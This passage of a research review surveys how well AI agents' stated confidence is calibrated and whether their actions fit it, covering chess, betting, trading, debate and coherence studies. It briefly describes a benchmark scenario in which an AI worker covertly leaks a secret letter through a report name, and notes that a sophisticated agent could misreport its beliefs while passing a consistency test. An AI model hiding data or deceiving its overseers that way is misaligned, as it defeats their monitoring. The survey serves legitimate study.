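
The trained model's confidence contained some information that step number and length did not. When Hathidara removed the part those two could predict, the remainder still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's remainder was close to chance. He couldn't use the within-task comparisons here because the recordings had only one run per task.

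### Calibration at different points in a run

Lin and colleagues extend the problem to calibration. They collect the agent's forecast of success at chosen checkpoints, such as every step, and pair each forecast with the outcome of its run. Their trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) is the ordinary ECE of these pairs. The rule for choosing checkpoints must not depend on the forecasts, because a researcher who looked only at steps where the agent sounded sure would get a biased sample.

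In their first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require the agent to combine facts from several articles. It had at most six steps per question. TC-ECE was 0.125, which hides a steady drift from underconfidence to overconfidence:

| Step | Runs still going | Average forecast | Success rate | Overconfidence | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
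| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

Most successful runs ended at step 3, so most runs that continued were in trouble, and the agent didn't lower its forecasts nearly enough. The last column applies isotonic regression, which replaces each stated number with a fitted success rate without reversing the order of the forecasts. This reduced TC-ECE to 0.028, an excellent score, but left the forecasts at steps 4 to 6 about as wrong as before. An engineer who used the corrected forecasts to decide which runs to stop would be misled at those steps, when most of the remaining runs were in trouble.

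The signed gap at each step, reported with the number of runs, is easier to interpret than the ECE of the worst step. In this experiment, the worst step's ECE was 2.3 times the pooled value, but a simulated forecaster that is calibrated at every step typically has a ratio of 2.2, because the later steps have few runs and chance inflates their ECE.

The drift also appeared in longer runs. In ALFWorld, where runs last up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and became overconfident late in the run, as described earlier. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts were 30 points too high at the start and 83 points too high over the last ten steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, replaying the HotpotQA questions, was overconfident at every step, and the gap again grew towards the end.

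Lin and colleagues then compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. This baseline was a simple regression, fitted to other runs, that estimated how often runs succeed once they have reached a given step.

| Agent and task | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | Brier, stated | Brier, step number | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
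| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The baseline has an unfair advantage on TC-ECE and the Brier score because it learned the success rate from recorded outcomes and the agent did not. Knowing that rate doesn't improve AUROC, so AUROC is the fairer test. Stated confidence was clearly worse than the step number in ALFWorld. The small differences for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA could easily be luck, given how many comparisons Lin and colleagues made. Gemini's confidence ranked HotpotQA runs better than the step number, but those runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number provided almost no information. Stated confidence therefore didn't beat the baseline consistently, and a researcher has to repeat the comparison for each new agent and task.

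Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means its forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed. This may reflect the step number more than Llama's judgement of individual runs. Its average forecast was roughly 60% in the first ten steps and above 80% in the last ten, and the runs that lasted that long mostly failed. Comparing forecasts at the same step, as Hathidara does, would separate the two explanations. Isotonic regression brought Llama's TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by changing nearly every forecast to 11%, the share of steps that belonged to successful runs. Its AUROC after the correction was 0.50.

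At each step, a fair baseline may use only what an observer knows by then. This rules out the final length of the run, which nobody knows at step 2. On HotpotQA, adding that length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, because 77% of the three-step runs succeeded and only 13% of the six-step runs did.

### Estimates fitted to the whole run

After a run has finished, the researcher can use everything in its log, including the run's length. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The method computes 48 numbers for each run from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and it ignores the agent's stated confidence. The numbers describe how token probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, the first and last steps, and the run's overall shape, such as its number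 of steps.

A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers into a probability of success. It works like Platt scaling, but with 48 inputs instead of the stated confidence alone, and its weights come from runs with known outcomes. A reduced version penalises large weights in a way that sets many of them to zero, which helps when there are only a few hundred runs to learn from. These are its results on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam):

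| Task | ECE, stated | ECE, fitted | AUROC, stated | AUROC, fitted | Brier, stated | Brier, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The large improvements in ECE are the least surprising result, since the model was fitted to outcomes from the same kind of task, which the agent hadn't seen. It would be fairer to compare the fitted model with stated confidence recalibrated on the same runs. The gains in AUROC are better evidence that token probabilities contain information missing from stated confidence, at least on the first two tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AUROC is only slightly better. The combination of a low Brier score and a weak AUROC there suggests that the agent failed nearly every question and that the fitted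 model mainly learned to predict failure.

A model fitted to one set of tasks can rank runs well on another even when its confidence level is wrong. Zhang and colleagues fitted the reduced model to runs on the MMLU-Pro exam questions and applied it unchanged to Humanity's Last Exam. AUROC was 0.645, the same as for a model fitted directly to that exam, but ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.50, presumably because the agent succeeds far more often on MMLU-Pro. Transfer from SimpleQA to HotpotQA worked well on both measures, while transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA worsened both.

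Zhang and colleagues also fitted one model to seven sets of questions and tested it on the GAIA assistant tasks, which it hadn't seen. Its ECE was 0.12, slightly better than the 0.14 of a model fitted to GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.65 compared with 0.69). They present this as a step towards a universal calibrator. Calibration transferred badly in some of the other tests, so anyone who uses such a model on a new task should still check it against a sample of outcomes.

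Much simpler token measures can also outperform stated confidence. For his untrained agent, Hathidara averaged how spread out the token probabilities were at each step, treating more spread as less confidence. This measure had AUROCs of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop, compared with 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 for stated confidence. Part of the difference is because he counted missing confidence numbers as 50%. On the steps where the agent gave a usable number, stated confidence reached 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld.

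### Questions with known probabilities

All of these methods estimate success rates from outcomes, so they need many runs. A researcher who already knows the true probability of an event can compare the stated number with it directly and can find an error with a single question.

Michael and colleagues built such a test, LifeEval, from US life tables. It gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$ years, the table gives

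$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the probability that the person reaches age $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability of dying at that age after reaching it.

With a margin of one year, the 11 models' stated probabilities averaged 34%, and the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they averaged 81%, and the true probability was 92%. Only the margin changed, so differences in subject or wording can't explain why the stated probabilities changed less than the true ones. Across all the questions, the correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's stated probabilities averaged 80% when the true average was 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 53% when the true average was 54%. Some of the models' training data may have included the life tables.

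*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) creates known probabilities by simulation. A program generates a complete situation, including the outcome, and then writes a short memo that leaves out some of the facts. Different situations can produce the same memo. The true probability of an event is the share of those situations in which it occurs, with each situation weighted by how likely the program is to generate it. The memos concern peer review, companies that may default on their debts, and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter.

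In the leak scenario, the worker files a report whose name contains random letters. Half the time it secretly replaces one of them, at a fixed position, with the secret letter. The memo reveals that the secret is one of $m$ possible letters, and suppose the letter at the fixed position is among them. A leak always produces such a match, and a random letter does so with probability $m/26$, so

$$\Pr(\text{leak}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{m}{26}}=\frac{26}{26+m}$$

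With eight possible letters, the answer is 76.5%. The memo doesn't explain the rule, so a model has to infer it from example memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues measure the error of a stated probability $q$ by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probability $p$:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the model's expected extra logarithmic loss from stating $q$ instead of $p$. Unlike ECE, it penalises a model that assigns every paper a 24% chance of acceptance, the overall acceptance rate. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two subjects.

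More examples didn't always help. When the number of example memos on peer review rose from 0 to 50, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.20 to 0.41. For an event with a true probability of 50%, that is like the stated probability moving from 79% to 87%. With the same examples, average divergence fell from 0.25 to 0.20 for Jev, a model built to return probabilities directly.

The known probabilities also let researchers test the statistics themselves. Dai and colleagues gave the true probabilities to a program that estimates calibration error from sampled outcomes. The program measured the largest gap across about 50 overlapping groups of cases, such as theoretical papers or companies in a recession. The correct answer was zero, but the estimate shrank as the sample grew and was still positive at every sample size they tried. Researchers can run the same check on their own analysis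 code before using it on an agent's numbers.

Neither test covers an agent's estimates of its own chance of success. No table or formula gives the true probability, but a researcher can approximate it by saving a run at a given step and restarting the agent from there many times. A hundred restarts measure it to within about 10 percentage points, but they check only one stated number.

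## Whether agents act on the confidence they state

When a model answers a quiz question and rates its confidence in the answer, researchers can check only whether the rating was right. When an agent takes actions, they can also check whether its actions fit the confidence it states. For example, if an agent writes that a patch has a 60% chance of working and deploys it anyway, researchers can ask whether an agent that believed that number would have deployed it. They can do this without knowing whether the patch worked, as long as they know the possible consequences of each choice.

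### A payoff table and a threshold

Suppose the coding agent can deploy its patch at once or send it to an engineer, who catches any fault. A broken deployment costs $500 and a review costs $100:

| Choice | Cost if the patch works | Cost if the patch is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | $0 | $500 |
| Send for review | $100 | $100 |

If the agent believes that the patch works with probability $p$, it should deploy when

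$$500(1-p)<100\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>0.8$$

An agent that states 60% confidence and deploys accepts an expected cost of $200 to save the $100 cost of a review. One that states 90% and asks for a review pays $100 to avoid an expected cost of $50. Both choices are inconsistent with the stated confidence, and the expected waste is $500 times the difference between that confidence and 0.8. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* uses the same measure and calls it regret.

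Suppose two agents each deploy 100 patches, of which 60 work. The first stated 90% confidence in every patch and the second stated 60%. Each loses $20,000, twice what it would have cost to review every patch. The first agent acted sensibly on a number that was too high, so correcting its numbers would correct its choices. The second agent's numbers were right, but it ignored them. Better calibration can't help the second agent, but a short program that applied the 80% rule to its numbers would send every patch for review.

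### Wrong numbers and ignored numbers

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan and colleagues found that the problem was mostly overconfidence. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. The models could accept or decline each coding task, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure, so accepting had a positive expected return when the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from its own decisions, so a cautious model could decline at 60% and still count as rational. Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved somewhat like this. After failures in the first few tasks, it accepted only about half of the offers, the ideal share, while its stated confidence fell only a little.

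*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports an even closer match between numbers and decisions. Agents based on three commercial models each reached a yes-or-no conclusion about whether returns were predictable and stated the probability that their forecasting model would beat the historical average in later data. In all 3,990 runs, the conclusion was positive exactly when that probability was at least 50%. The agents may simply have derived one answer from the other. In the main experiment, the positive conclusions came with average probabilities of 59% to 69%, but the forecasting models beat the historical average only 35% to 48% of the time. Once the conclusion was known, the probability added almost nothing to predictions of which forecasting models would do so.

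*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* looks at first like a clear case of the second problem, since its models kept answering almost every question when mistakes carried large penalties. The paper also measured how often each decision fitted the model's own stated confidence, and what the model would have scored if a program had applied the right threshold to that confidence. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of at least 10 points, with scores scaled by the size of the penalty:

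| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

Applying the threshold to stated confidence improved the scores of all ten models tested, so their stated confidence held information they hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, so their stated confidence was also too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions were the most consistent with its stated confidence, but it had the worst score after the threshold was applied. This is possible because a model that states high confidence on every question can answer them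 all and remain consistent.

The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An overconfident agent that always acts will look rational when the threshold is 50%, but irrational when it is 91% or higher, as it is with the penalties in the table. At penalties of 5 points or less, these models' decisions mostly fitted their confidence too. A study of consistency therefore needs payoffs that put the threshold in the middle of the confidence levels the agent states.

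*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

### A hidden piece in chess

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) recorded an agent's move and belief together on every turn of a chess variant. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, which is the king at first. From the fourth turn on, a player may secretly pass that status to another piece, and may do so again 15 moves later. The software logs every transfer, so the Regent's true location on each turn is known afterwards. With each move, the agent gave a short list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be, a probability for each, and the remaining probability for all other pieces. Its opponent was always the same simple chess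 program.

The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 80 games. The model made 62 captures of pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being the Regent. One of those pieces was the Regent (none of 22 in the first batch of games and one of 40 in the second). A calibrated agent would have been right at least 31 times on average.

Joshi compared these beliefs with a uniform guess, which divides the probability equally among the opponent's remaining pieces. Across all captures in the first batch, the Brier score was 0.1445 for the agent and 0.0203 for the uniform guess. The high-confidence captures accounted for 99% of the difference.

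Captures are a biased sample, and the bias improves the uniform guess's score. Joshi points out that a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the Regent. While the king is still the Regent, ordinary chess rules protect it from capture, so no capture in that phase can take the Regent. A uniform guess can score as low as 0.0203 only if at most about 2% of the captures took the Regent, and any forecaster that gives low probabilities does well on such a sample.

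But the bias doesn't justify a hit rate of 1 in 62. The agent knew the rules and could see which pieces were easy to take, so it should have lowered its confidence for those pieces. A correct capture also ends the game, so each game can have at most one, but this wouldn't reduce a calibrated agent's hit rate either. If every such capture had a 50% chance of being right, games would contain two on average, one of them right.

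Scoring every turn avoids the problem of looking only at captures. Joshi scored each square the agent named on every turn with a usable reply, except for the opening moves in which the rules reveal the answer. The agent's Brier score was again worse than that of the uniform guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. The gap grew to about 0.10 when he left out a few more early moves. This sample also has a weakness, because the share of usable replies fell from 86% in the agent's first 25 moves to 48% in the next 25.

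No other predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess either, including a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The agent was wrong to claim that it knew where the Regent was, because the opponent moved its royal status at almost random times and nobody could have known.

For other models, Joshi has only a few high-confidence captures:

| Model | Correct captures | Rate | 95% interval |
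|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0% to 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token budget | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% | 21% to 78% |

Joshi considers this a weaker form of the same failure, but a calibrated agent that stated 50% each time would also get four correct captures out of eight. The lower four rows are too uncertain to rank.

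Joshi warns in his abstract about systems that let an agent act on its own stated confidence, and his 62 captures justify the warning. But they are evidence that the agents were poorly calibrated, not that they failed to act on their beliefs. An agent that gives a piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent has an excellent reason to capture it, because capturing the Regent wins the game immediately.

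His evidence on consistency is separate and harder to interpret. The agent made 91 captures on turns when it had named at least two candidate squares, and 67 of those captures were on squares it hadn't named, about as many as chance would produce. But chess players capture pieces for many reasons, and a queen is worth taking even if it isn't the Regent. In one game the agent put 70% and 20% on two squares, captured on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the Regent happened to be there. A more direct test would count the turns on which the agent could have captured a piece it rated more than 50% likely to be the Regent but did something else.

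### Tests that don't need the payoffs

In chess, as in most real work, researchers don't know how much an agent values each result. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for properties that a sincere belief should have regardless of the payoffs. They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients from four sources: heart disease records, diabetes records, and two expert-built models of illness in children with fever or persistent crying. Each AI model stated the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide in a separate one. The researchers used 200 cases for each of the 16 combinations of AI model and source, and repeated each case five times.

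Their sufficiency test asks whether the choice contains information that the number lacks. If $p$ is the stated probability, $a$ the choice and $\theta$ the patient's true condition (1 if ill), a sincere and complete report should satisfy

$$\Pr(\theta=1\mid p,a)=\Pr(\theta=1\mid p)$$

Suppose a model gives each of 90 patients a 30% chance of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 30 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second turn out to have it, the 30% was perfectly calibrated (27 of 90). But the patients the model diagnosed were more likely to have the condition than those it ruled out, and its stated confidence did not reflect that difference.

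The monotonicity test asks whether choices move in the right direction as the number rises. With $q_a(p)$ the share of cases at probability $p$ in which the model chooses $a$, and $d_a$ the extra value of that choice when the patient is ill,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\le\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a\qquad\text{whenever } p<p'$$

Nobody knows the $d_a$, so Yamin and colleagues searched for values that satisfy the condition. They proved that a pattern of choices passes both tests exactly when a roughly rational decision maker who held the stated beliefs could have produced it.

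All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help. But most of the failures were small. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, six were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way, and one (Llama on fever) failed.

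A small failure of sufficiency can occur even when a model reports its confidence sincerely. Models round their numbers, so a model may report beliefs of 48% and 52% both as 50% but choose different diagnoses. Their judgement also varies between conversations, so the choice works like a second opinion, and two noisy opinions predict better than one. Researchers could measure the effect of this variation by asking for the probability again in a new conversation. If the second number improves the prediction as much as the choice does, the result gives no reason to think the model held information back.

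### Beliefs decoded from the model's activity

Two studies tried to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of relying on its own report. Both trained simple programs, called probes, to recover a fact about the situation from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and open a door on a small grid. The probes gave a distribution $\hat q$ over possible states, such as the agent's position. The researchers then inferred from the agent's moves how much it seemed to value each state, and measured how far the chosen move $a$ fell short of the best one:

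$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(s,a')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(s,a)\big]$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is the inferred value of the state reached by making move $a$ from $s$. The gap averaged 0.467 when the agent had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, while the probes' accuracy at finding the agent's position fell from 35% to 13%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped the agent use what it knew but didn't give it a clearer picture of the grid.

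That conclusion is fragile because it depends on the value estimates. The estimates from before reasoning predicted the agent's next move 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. The estimates from after reasoning predicted it 45% of the time. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so some of the change in the gap may come from the estimates rather than the agent.

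The model's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction. Its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning in the decisions examined. Only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its reports about the current state switching between right and wrong.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games with two moves and a printed payoff table. The opponent chose each move with a fixed probability, so the best move could be calculated exactly. Beliefs decoded from the models' internal activity were more accurate than stated beliefs in four of five comparisons across these and two other games. In about 95% of the payoff-table games, the model would have earned more by always choosing the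 best reply to its own decoded belief. The same pattern held for stated beliefs.

Not all of that loss comes from unused beliefs. If the payoffs are drawn independently at random, one move gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does in half of such games. In the paper's printed example, one move gives 9.6 or 7.9 and the other gives 4.2 or 4.4. A model that picks the worse move there has misread the table or favours a letter, and these models did favour certain letters. The prompt also told them to reply with only a single letter, which left no room for visible reasoning. Still, when Sobotka and colleagues put the decoded belief into the prompt, the models changed their moves a lot but didn't consistently earn more.

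### Bets and trades

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events and then had them bet on those events at market prices. No model bet in line with its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs. Nearly all the models had bet correctly when the market mispriced a fair coin, so they understood the task.

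However, a fair coin cannot reveal one likely mistake, which is betting on the more likely outcome regardless of price, because neither side is more likely. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market price implies 80% should bet against it because the price is too high, but a model making this mistake would bet on it. The models also saw the market price only when they bet, and a model that adopted the price as its new belief would have no reason to prefer either side.

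A similar confusion may explain the stakes in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026). Grok's stakes correlated at 0.85 with its confidence but only 0.13 with its edge, the difference between its own probability and the market's. The paper calls this disciplined, Kelly-like betting, but profit depends on the edge.

The company Nof1 asked models for a confidence figure with every action in Alpha Arena, the best-known trading contest between models. In October 2025 it gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. The figure had to be between 0 and 1, but Nof1's published description doesn't name an event that the figure refers to. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* prints one trade in full. Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin at $108,026 with a confidence of 0.72, planning to sell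 at $111,000 for a profit or at $106,361 for a loss.

The 0.72 could be the probability of reaching the profit target before the loss limit. On that reading, and ignoring fees, the trade was worthwhile above

$$\frac{108{,}026-106{,}361}{111{,}000-106{,}361}\approx 0.36$$

which is also how often a price with no trend would reach the target first. Confidence of 0.72 easily justifies the purchase, but so would 0.40, so the decision to buy is a weak test of the number.

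The rest of the log makes this reading doubtful. Nearly 16 hours later bitcoin had reached $110,857.50, and a price with no trend would then have hit the target first about 97% of the time. Claude's confidence was still 0.72. Each prompt had listed the original figure among the details of the open position, so the agent may simply have copied it. (The trade closed at a profit soon afterwards.)

Nof1 wrote during the trading contest that Qwen 3 regularly reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that this pattern "appears decoupled from actual trading performance". Qwen finished first with $12,231 and GPT-5 last with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, but six final balances can't show whether a model's confident trades did better than its less confident ones. Luck could also have produced these standings. *Zero alpha*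 (2025) simulated random trading in the same currencies with similar borrowing, and the models' results fell within the range of the random ones.

Alpha Arena also cannot show that agents choose to act on their confidence, because Nof1 instructed them in the prompt to base the size of each position on it. A later contest could get usable data by asking agents for the probability that a trade will reach its profit target before its loss limit, and letting them set the position size without that instruction.

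### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose the coding agent states 90% and sends its patch for review, although the payoff table favours deploying. The agent may care about something the table omits. For example, training to avoid irreversible actions might lead it to treat a broken deployment as costing more than $1,000. A researcher can always find payoffs that explain a single choice, but if the same agent deploys similar patches at 60%, no fixed set of payoffs explains both choices. The researcher can also change the price of a review. Even an agent with a hidden dislike of failures should deploy more often when reviews become expensive.

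The agent may instead believe the confidence it states but act on it poorly. Researchers can test for this by giving the agent the probability, as Moon did. Small open models still ignored the threshold almost completely, so false reports of confidence can't explain their failure.

If the reported confidence is false or incomplete, the agent's choices may separate good patches from bad ones that it gave the same number. The cause could be rounding, a habit of writing one particular number, or deliberate concealment, and the sufficiency test can't show which. Passing the test doesn't prove honesty either, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass, for instance by choosing actions that match the false numbers.

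The belief may also have changed between the two requests. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations so that stating a number couldn't influence the decision, while Joshi asked for the number and the decision in one reply so that both referred to the same moment. Joshi cites a study of another game in which asking again about a frozen position changed the answer 34.8% of the time. A researcher who uses separate requests should ask for the number several times and count a decision as a mismatch only if it conflicts with nearly all of the numbers given.

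## Whether the stated numbers are coherent and truthful

Suppose a coding agent gives its patch a 70% chance of passing all the hidden tests. In a separate conversation, a copy of the agent gives the same patch a 50% chance of failing at least one. Exactly one of these events will happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so a researcher can tell that the estimates are inconsistent without running the tests.

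### Bets that lose either way

Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. To see what goes wrong otherwise, treat each probability as a price at which the agent will trade. A bettor sells the agent one ticket that pays $1 if the patch passes, for $0.70, and another that pays $1 if it fails, for $0.50:

| Outcome | Agent pays | Agent receives | Agent's result |
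|---|---|---|---|
| The patch passes | $1.20 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| The patch fails | $1.20 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |

If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bettor would buy both tickets from the agent instead. Bets that guarantee the agent a loss are called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed using this theorem to test language models, since a computer can search for such bets without knowing any outcomes.

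Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran the test on 15 models. They measured incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with total stakes of 1:

$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, $M_{ij}$ is 1 if that event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the stake, which is negative when the bettor sells. For the coding agent, selling half a ticket on each event guarantees a profit of 0.10. This amount also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Moving them to 60% and 40% changes each by 10 points, and changing both by less than that would not make them coherent.

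For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the models in the study received the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events based on the next day's return, such as a fall of more than one standard deviation. Each question went to a separate session, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B put the chance of a small fall at 40.00%, a small rise at 38.33%, and one or the other at 81.67%, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If tickets paid 1 and were priced at these probabilities, a bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two, sell a third of a ticket on the combination, and make 0.011 whatever the stock did.

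All 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave incoherent probabilities on average. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At least one of Mistral Small 3.2's 14 probabilities would typically have to move by about 20 points to make the set coherent. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The models had little room to differ in accuracy because daily returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who took every probability from that curve would expect a score of about 0.205.

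Andrews and Sarkar tested the effects of wording only on GPT-OSS-120B. An irrelevant sentence from the user could raise the model's incoherence about tenfold. "My gut says the probability is around 70%" and a remark about feeling optimistic had the largest effects, but a note about a phone battery at 70% also had an effect. This is likely because the same sentence accompanied every question. If it pulls the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 70%, they add up to more than 100%.

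Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. This helps anyone who needs probabilities that add up, but it is a weaker test, because a model that sees all the questions can make its probabilities add up without judging any event better.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

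A similar test works across two models when a debate has exactly one winner. If both sides are calibrated, their average confidence levels over many debates add up to 100%, because each side's average equals its share of wins. In a single debate, two sensible forecasters' confidence levels could add up to more than 100%, since each may have arguments that the other hasn't seen.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 three-round policy debates and had the models privately state their chances of winning. The average was 72.9% at first and 83.3% in the final round, so the two sides' stated chances added up to about 146% and then 167%. If each debate had one winner, the average should have been 50% regardless of the quality of the judging, so the models were overconfident by about 23 points on average at the start and 33 at the end.

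Differences in skill can't explain the rise in confidence either, because models' average confidence still rose from 64% to 75% when they debated copies of themselves. Even when told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they went from 50% to 57%. The rise is particularly odd because each round also showed them their opponent's arguments. However, a model told to defend a position may carry that role into its private estimate, so the same model might be less overconfident as a neutral observer.

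As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Two later debate studies are similar, but their agents answered questions, so more than one agent could be right. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated problems of cause and effect, and their confidence rose sharply once they agreed on an answer. Some rise is reasonable because agreement is evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time, while those given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time.

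### Own ability or common difficulty

An agent could state a sensible probability without knowing anything about itself, because some bugs are hard for every model and an agent that recognises them can rank its patches fairly well. But an engineer choosing between two agents needs to know which is better at this particular bug.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for that second kind of knowledge in 20 models, some as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six question sets, each with 421 to 1,000 questions, on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In the main test, they asked each model whether it could answer a question, yes or no, before it tried.

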